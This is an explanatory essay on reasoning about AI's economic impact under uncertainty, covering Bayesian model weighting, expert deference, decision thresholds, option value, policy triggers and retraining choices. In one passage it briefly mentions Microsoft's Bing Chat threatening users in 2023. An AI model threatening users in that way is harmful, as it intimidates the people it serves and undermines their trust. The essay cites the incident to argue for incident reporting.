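The numbers in this example are illustrative. Three models give different probabilities that US growth will exceed 5% by 2035. In the first, AI spreads like earlier technologies. In the second, AI automates much office work, but tasks that still need people hold growth back. In the third, AI does most research. The reader weights each model by their own probability that it is the right one to use.

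| Model | Weight | Chance of growth above 5% | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | 0.6 | 1% | 0.6 points |
| Automation with bottlenecks | 0.3 | 8% | 2.4 points |
| AI does research | 0.1 | 50% | 5.0 points |
| Total | 1.0 | | 8% |

The reader's answer is 8%, and well over half of it comes from the research model, which they find least plausible. Halving that model's weight and giving the difference to the ordinary-technology model, their favourite, lowers the answer to about 5.6%. Changing the ordinary-technology model's estimate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the answer only to 7.5%. Time spent refining the favourite model is therefore mostly wasted here, and the reader would learn more by asking whether the research model deserves a weight of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, and whether its 50% estimate is reasonable.

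Now suppose that US output per hour grows by an average of at least 3.5% a year over 2027 and 2028. The reader had thought this would have a 10% chance if the ordinary model was right, 30% with bottlenecks and 60% if AI does research. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the matching probability, giving 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06. Dividing by their sum, 0.21, makes the weights add up to one again. The new weights are about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29, and the answer is

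0.29 × 1% + 0.43 × 8% + 0.29 × 50% ≈ 18%

If productivity does not grow that fast, the weights become about 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05, and the probability falls to 5.3%. Before the data arrive, the reader has a 21% chance of moving to 18% and a 79% chance of moving to 5.3%. The weighted average of these two results is 8%, which has to match the reader's current probability. A reader who expects the data to raise their probability on average should raise it now.

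The calculation updates only the weights, but high productivity growth might also make growth above 5% more likely within each model, in which case 18% is too low. All the models might also be wrong, so a reader could add a fourth line for "something else" with a wide range of outcomes.

### Choosing observations that separate the models

An observation is useful if its probability differs greatly between the models and neither outcome is very unlikely. The next table compares three possible observations, using the same starting weights and invented probabilities.

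| Observation by the end of 2028 | Chance under each model | Answer if it happens | Answer if not | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sets new records on tests | 90%, 95%, 99% | 8.4% | 3.0% | 0.8 points |
| Output per hour grows 3.5% a year | 10%, 30%, 60% | 18% | 5.3% | 4.2 points |
| A large industry triples output per worker | 0.2%, 2%, 15% | 36% | 7.4% | 1.2 points |

The productivity figures are far more useful than either new test records or a large industry tripling its output per worker. All three models predict new test records, so seeing them hardly helps the reader choose between the models. The tripling would be strong evidence, but the reader gives it only about a 2% chance of happening.

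Finding such observations is harder when people disagree about the distant future. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for the study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The "concerned" half, all of them experts in relevant subjects, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical half, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

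*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the study as an exploration of the limits of collaboration between people who disagree about AI risk. Neither side changed its view much during the study. The participants expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. The groups were much closer on the probability of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%, though that question also covered outcomes short of extinction. Much of their dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could become dangerous, so the most useful observations would be about how fast AI is changing.

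Bayes' rule shows why the gap is hard to close. If both sides agree that an alarming discovery is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, making that discovery would raise the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned from 20% to 71%, so the gap would grow. Sceptics would need evidence more than 800 times as likely under catastrophe to reach even odds. Equally strong reassuring evidence would lower the concerned to 2.4% and the sceptics to 0.01%, closing most of the gap. If the two sides disagree about what a discovery would mean, they should settle that before looking for it.

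An outsider who wants one number from such a dispute has to choose how to average the two forecasts. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one side is right but can't tell which. The geometric mean gives the sceptics' extreme confidence more influence, and Ord and colleagues' formula is a reason not to do that if the confidence rests on a single argument.

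### Responsiveness or overreaction?

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts for AGI to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Many others did the same. The Metaculus crowd, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also shifted to later dates in 2025. Well-known forecasters who publish their dates repeatedly and revised them between January and April 2026 generally expected AGI sooner than they had before.

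Part of the move to later dates in 2025 did not require any bad news. Someone who thinks AGI has a steady 10% chance of arriving each year always has a median about six and a half years away, so their median date moves a year later for every year that AGI does not arrive. A revision counts as a change of mind only if the date moves by more or less than the forecaster's earlier probabilities implied.

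A good forecaster may also change direction. Anyone who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it now, so good revisions are hard to predict. But if the probabilities are well founded, the squares of all the changes until a question settles should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, that is 0.25.

Going from 50% to 30% and back adds 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to the sum of squared changes and leaves the forecaster as unsure as before. One such round trip proves little, since the evidence may really have pointed one way and then the other. But if a forecaster made one every year on a ten-year question, the sum would reach 0.8, which is more than three times the amount expected from good updating and would be strong evidence of overreaction.

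The published revisions are too few and use too many definitions of AGI to properly test whether forecasters respond to evidence. Some evidence suggests they do. Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, and in early 2026 new models and faster coding at AI companies gave forecasters real reasons to expect AGI sooner. On the other hand, AI improved steadily while opinions swung, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* finds seven pieces of evidence from that year less decisive than they first appear, partly because AI still struggles with messy work such as managing a real shop.

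Some overreaction seems likely, because so many forecasters revised their views together and they read one another's work. But steady test scores can't show whether they overreacted, because evidence that AI is speeding up research should change what a forecaster expects from the next few years, even if past progress was smooth. Revisions would be easier to judge if forecasters wrote down in advance which results would change their forecasts and by how much, as the reader in the worked example did.

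### When to defer to experts

Most people know less about AI than AI researchers do, and less about economic growth than economists do, so they have good reason to start from the experts' estimates. Somebody in the field has usually already thought of a newcomer's clever objection, and a newcomer who has just read a vivid scenario is poorly placed to judge how unusual that scenario is. Specialists' forecasts have also sometimes earned this trust, as they did over 25 years on the spread of nuclear weapons.

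The first problem with deferring to experts is deciding which ones to follow. AI researchers are not experts on productivity and economists are not experts on AI, and the well-informed people in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave answers that differed more than a hundredfold. Deferring also loses information if everybody does it, because a survey of a hundred people who all follow the same three experts contains only three opinions.

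Anyone can now consult an AI forecaster, which makes the choice more pressing. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two of them about a US-China treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His own movement was spending heavily to bring about such a treaty. The forecasters put its probability at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was too different from those AI systems had proved themselves on, and admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they challenged his views. His reason is fair, but it would be more convincing if he had given it before he saw the answers.

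Deferring to different sources on different questions avoids some of these problems. A reader can rely on METR for what AI does now and on labour economists for how firms have used it. For growth in 2035, a pooled distribution reflects the uncertainty better than any single expert's figure. Someone whose own estimate is 3%, but who settles on 8% after hearing from economists and modellers, should report both numbers. If they report only the 8%, anyone who averages it with the economists' and modellers' own forecasts will count those forecasts twice.

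## Deciding what to do when the probabilities are rough

A rough probability is often good enough for a decision, because it only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. The downsides of the available actions determine that threshold.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to prepare for AI that might transform its industry within ten years. It can ignore the possibility, prepare cheaply by training some staff and testing AI systems, or prepare fully by reorganising the whole business. The table shows invented costs, in millions of dollars, which include preparation and any damage.

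| Action | Slow change | Rapid change | Expected cost if rapid change has a 14% chance | Expected cost at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 100 | 14 | 50 |
| Prepare cheaply | 5 | 55 | 12 | 30 |
| Prepare fully | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

An action's expected cost is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. If rapid change has probability *p*, the expected cost is 100*p* for ignoring it, 5 + 50*p* for preparing cheaply, and 35 for preparing fully. To minimize expected cost, the firm should ignore the possibility if *p* is below 10%, prepare cheaply if it is between 10% and 60%, and prepare fully if it is above 60%.

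A manager who accepts the economists' average estimate of a 14% chance of rapid progress and a colleague who puts it at 50% should both prepare cheaply, so they don't need to agree on the probability first. If their only choices were to ignore the possibility or prepare fully, full preparation would make sense only above 35%, and they would choose differently. Looking for a good middle option can therefore be more useful than improving the forecast.

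The threshold for moving to a more expensive action is

extra cost if change is slow / (extra cost if change is slow + saving if change is rapid)

For cheap preparation, this gives 5/(5 + 45), or 10%. Meteorologists have used a simple version of this calculation since the early twentieth century to decide, for example, what chance of ice justifies treating a road.

The costs may be as uncertain as the probability. If cheap preparation prevented only $10 million of damage instead of $50 million, it would never be the best choice. An expected-cost calculation also counts a $100 million loss as exactly twice as bad as a $50 million loss. If the owners count the larger loss as $200 million because it would bankrupt the firm, the threshold for cheap preparation falls from 10% to about 3%.

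### Risk, uncertainty and ranges of probability

The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguishes risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer that covers 100,000 houses faces risk, because it knows from past records roughly how many will burn down each year and can treat the losses as a regular cost. Nobody has a comparable record of economies that developed human-level AI.

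Some researchers conclude that people shouldn't put numbers on such events at all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who call it meaningless to estimate the probability of AGI risk because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They are right that a figure such as 14% looks more precise than it is. But the firm still has to act, and if it does nothing to keep its costs down, it is behaving as though the probability were below 10%.

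A range of probabilities is a reasonable compromise. Suppose the firm can say only that the chance of rapid change is between 5% and 40%. Ignoring the possibility then has an expected cost of 5 to 40, cheap preparation 7.5 to 25, and full preparation 35. A cautious rule is to choose the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost, which here is cheap preparation. Another rule is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between an action's expected cost and that of the best action at the same probability. Cheap preparation has a regret of at most 2.5, compared with 15 for ignoring the possibility and 30 for full preparation.

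The rules can give different answers when the range is very wide. If the firm allowed any probability of rapid change from 0 to 100%, it would choose full preparation under the cautious rule but still choose cheap preparation under the regret rule. The cautious rule would then give the same answer however unlikely rapid change was, so the firm should first use whatever evidence it has to narrow the range.

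### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, a method from the US research institute RAND, looks for plans that do tolerably well across many possible futures. Analysts start with a plan and a definition of "tolerable", such as losing less than $60 million. They test the plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of the assumptions they are unsure about, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and test it again.

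Suppose the firm's cheap plan is tolerable in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures, and in 80 of the 100 failures its only AI supplier triples its prices. The firm could fix this weakness by signing a contract with a second supplier, without estimating how likely the price rise is. However, the 900 successes don't mean that the plan has a 90% chance of working, because the analysts chose which futures to simulate. A robust plan also usually does worse in any particular future than a plan designed for that future.

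The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* applies similar reasoning to public policy. It describes a hypothetical government that subsidised wages or training for radiologists because it expected AI to replace them, and wasted the money when AI didn't. Unemployment insurance supports people who lose their jobs in any occupation, so the government doesn't need to predict which occupations AI will affect. But the insurance may not help people who don't qualify for benefits or whose pay falls while they keep their jobs.

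### When waiting is worth its cost

Waiting has value, which economists call option value, if new evidence could change the decision and the firm could still act on it. Suppose rapid change has a 30% chance. The best immediate choice is to prepare cheaply, at an expected cost of $20 million. If the firm could wait a year, learn for certain whether rapid change was coming, and still prepare fully in time, its expected cost would be 0.3 × $35 million, or $10.5 million, a saving of $9.5 million.

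Waiting can also leave a firm too little time to prepare. If full preparation takes two years and rapid change, when it happens, arrives in one, a firm that waits suffers the whole loss in those cases, and its expected cost is 0.3 × 100, or 30. If the evidence arrives in time in only half of the cases where change is rapid, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × (0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 100), or 20.25, slightly more than that of preparing cheaply at once.

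The firm could also prepare cheaply now and upgrade if the evidence arrives. If upgrading brings its total cost to 35, and the evidence again arrives in time in half of the rapid cases, the expected cost is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 55), or 17. This is lower than the expected cost of either waiting or sticking with cheap preparation, because the early spending gives the firm some protection even if the evidence doesn't arrive in time.

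### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments face a similar choice, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks. AI systems improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Companies also keep much of the relevant information private, and pre-release tests don't reliably predict what a system will do in use.

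A government that acts early may write a rule that new techniques make less effective. For example, some governments apply requirements to an AI model if the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power each time it answers a question, so a model could become more capable without crossing that threshold. A government that writes such a rule needs an easy way to revise it.

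Demanding proof before acting is also a bet, because it works only if change is slow or the proof arrives in time. If the firm in the table insisted on 95% certainty when the true probability was 30%, it would do nothing and face an expected cost of 30 instead of 20.

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof can prevent people from gathering the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong, and no rule required one. They also point out that defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. Those examples show that such calls can be insincere, but the danger in both cases turned out to be real, so a fair test would also count warnings that proved false.

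Casper and colleagues recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks. This is often a good, inexpensive way to prepare, since the information is useful whether change is slow or rapid. Complying still takes companies time and money, and the reports don't protect anyone if nobody acts on them.

Stronger precautions harm people when the forecast is wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. If hospitals had stopped, patients would now be waiting longer for doctors to read their scans. Excessive caution about AI can also hurt patients. A country that had delayed AI-supported breast screening until no doubts remained would have missed cancers like those the Swedish trial found. These patients are hard to identify, so a government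 may underestimate the harm caused by delay.

### Setting a trigger in advance

A trigger commits somebody to a prepared response once a named measure crosses a threshold. It makes waiting safer because nobody has to design the response during a crisis. Senator Bennet (2024) gives an example of what can happen without a trigger. After the 2008 financial crisis, political conflict in Congress let expanded unemployment benefits lapse when unemployment was nearly 10%. But the extensions that Congress improvised in the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions compare well with common proposals for automatic triggers, so the main argument for such triggers is that Congress might fail next time.

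Several US proposals from 2026 include triggers:

- Senator Ron Wyden's bill would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.
- Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) describes Senator Brian Schatz's plan for an automatic government-wide response if unemployment exceeds 5.5% for two quarters. Regulators and grant programmes would have to give priority to employment.
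- The bill in Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs, and raise the tax rate if unemployment rises.

All three use the unemployment rate, which is familiar and published every month but can miss people who stop looking for work. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected unemployment of only 6% in both 2030 and 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, which would trigger Schatz's response but not Wyden's. But they also expected labour force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline. If unemployment rose from 5% now to 6% then, the share of adults with jobs would fall from about 59% to 52%. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs would be a better measure, because retirement hardly affects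 it.

Claims for unemployment benefits are an even less reliable measure. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 did not rise along with unemployment. A trigger based on claims might never have fired.

A lower threshold for triggering a response gives more time to act but causes more false alarms. The best level depends on how long the response takes and how much harm a false alarm does. If a programme takes nine months to set up, its trigger must fire at least nine months before people need the money. Extending benefits does little harm if the cause turns out to be an ordinary recession, so it can have a low threshold. A new tax on AI would need a higher threshold, or better evidence that AI was the cause. The plan should also state when the response ends.

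### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Expected value can give absurd answers when the stakes have no limit. Suppose somebody adds a disaster to the firm's table, with a one in a million chance and a cost of $1,000 trillion. Its expected cost is $1 billion, so if full preparation cut that chance by a tenth, it would save an expected $100 million. By this calculation, the firm should prepare fully because of an invented number, even if it gave ordinary rapid change no chance.

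In the problem Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe the promise, but however small a probability you give it, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. People have proposed several limits to avoid this conclusion, but each has drawbacks.

You could cap how much any outcome counts, so that a stranger couldn't persuade you just by promising ever larger rewards. But if you set the cap at a billion deaths, you would have no reason to prefer a disaster that killed one billion people to one that killed eight billion.

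A rule of ignoring any probability below, say, one in a million gives different answers depending on the period you apply it to. A factory that applied the rule each day would ignore a daily one in two million chance of a fatal explosion, although that chance would add up to almost 1% over 50 years. If the factory applied the rule to each decade, it would not ignore the same risk.

Becoming more sceptical as the promised reward grows can guard against exaggeration. If a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to be true, the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. But some extreme claims are true, and a general in 1939 who applied this rule too strictly would have dismissed physicists' warnings that a single bomb could destroy a city.

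Every limit has such problems, but many decisions about AI don't need a limit. A 14% chance of rapid progress is an ordinary probability, and in the firm's table, cheap preparation is worthwhile even without a vast outcome. A useful check is to remove the most extreme outcome and see whether the recommended action changes. If it does, the decision depends on evidence about a very small probability and how much the action would reduce it. Such evidence sometimes exists. For example, astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, so governments have good reason to pay for tracking them even though a large impact in any given year is extremely unlikely.

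### A worker deciding whether to retrain

Suppose a 40-year-old office clerk wonders whether to retrain for work in healthcare. The decision depends partly on the chance of losing the current job, not just the chance of rapid AI progress. If rapid progress has a 30% chance, and the job has a 50% chance of disappearing with rapid progress and a 5% chance without it, the overall chance of losing the job is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 18.5%.

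The clerk has three options, with invented costs over ten years. Staying in the job without retraining costs nothing if the clerk keeps it and $150,000 in lost pay if not. An evening course costs $5,000 and cuts that loss to $90,000. A two-year nursing degree costs $70,000 in either case, after allowing for fees, lost pay and later earnings. The course is the best choice if the chance of losing the job is between 8% and 72%, and the degree is best above that. The clerk's estimate falls within that range, so the clerk should take the course. Someone who put the chance of rapid progress at 80% would calculate a 41% chance of losing the job and should also take the course.

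At a probability of 18.5%, a $5,000 course is worthwhile only if it cuts the loss by more than about $27,000. In a policy framework for AI's effects on work, Anthropic (2026) describes the evidence on traditional government retraining as mixed, but reports significant income gains from shorter programmes linked to particular employers and industries. The clerk should therefore look for a course whose graduates local employers are already hiring.

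Healthcare also seems a fairly robust choice. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey mostly expected jobs for health professionals and personal care workers to increase by 2030, and jobs for general clerks to decrease. Their ranking of occupations hardly changed when they assumed rapid AI progress. But care work often pays less, and wages could fall further if many displaced workers moved into it at once.

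The clerk can keep the nursing degree as an option by saving for it and deciding in advance when to apply. For example, the clerk might apply if the employer leaves two vacancies in the department unfilled, or if local job advertisements for clerks fall by a third within a year. Waiting until the job has gone would be riskier, because the savings might run out and other displaced clerks might fill the places on the course.

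### A government choosing a labour policy

Karger and colleagues also asked economists how several policies would change growth and labour force participation in 2030, both overall and if AI progressed rapidly. Since the economists thought rapid progress unlikely, their overall answers mostly describe a world without it. The table gives median effects in percentage points.

| Policy | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid | Yearly GDP growth, overall | Yearly GDP growth, rapid |
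|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year | +0.5 | +1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Higher unemployment benefits for up to 18 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Retraining grants are forecast to help both growth and participation in both columns of the table, and economists favoured them while mostly opposing a job guarantee. But the forecasts depend on the economists being right about retraining, and several of them warned that rapid automation could outpace it. The table also leaves out income protection, the main purpose of unemployment benefits, so a government that cared only about growth and participation would see no reason to improve those benefits.

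Another option is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. Karger and colleagues cite a US study in which it shortened unemployment by about four months, raised total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself. Anthropic notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging, so a government could begin with a trial.

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not excuse failing to help workers now. This is convincing for policies that would also be useful if change is slow. For example, many US states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency benefits during the pandemic. Suppose new systems cost $5 billion and would spare 5 million people a three-month delay in payments of $1,500 a month.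 If the delay does harm worth half of the $22.5 billion in late payments, the new systems are worthwhile when the chance of needing them is above 44%. US unemployment has reached 10% in three separate downturns since 1980. If such downturns continue about once every 15 years, there is a 63% chance of at least one during a 15-year system's life, even if AI has no effect on jobs.

Anthropic suggests preparing in stages. At about 5% unemployment, the government would fund training, wage insurance and investment accounts for citizens. At about 10%, it would extend benefits and perhaps regulate how fast firms replace workers. If unemployment exceeded its historical peaks, the government would consider new taxes and a basic income. The stages depend mainly on the unemployment rate, and although Anthropic recommends watching labor force participation and wages too, it gives no thresholds for them.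 Anthropic also sells the technology that might cause the job losses, so it has an interest in which remedies governments choose, though it says it is willing to pay more tax.

Some measures suit a temporary shock but not a lasting one. Tax credits for firms that keep their staff can preserve jobs until demand recovers. If demand for those workers never recovers, the same credits keep people in jobs with no future and support unproductive firms. A government that doesn't know which kind of shock it faces could give the credits an end date and renew them only if hiring picks up.

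The forecast matters most for large policies that are hard to reverse. The basic income in Karger and colleagues' survey came with a 15% tax on all goods and services. Suppose a government calculated that this policy was worthwhile only if lasting mass unemployment was at least 40% likely. Someone who put the likelihood at 10% would then have reason to reject the policy, while someone who put it at 70% would have reason to support it. In that case, better evidence about AI's effect on jobs would be worth paying for.
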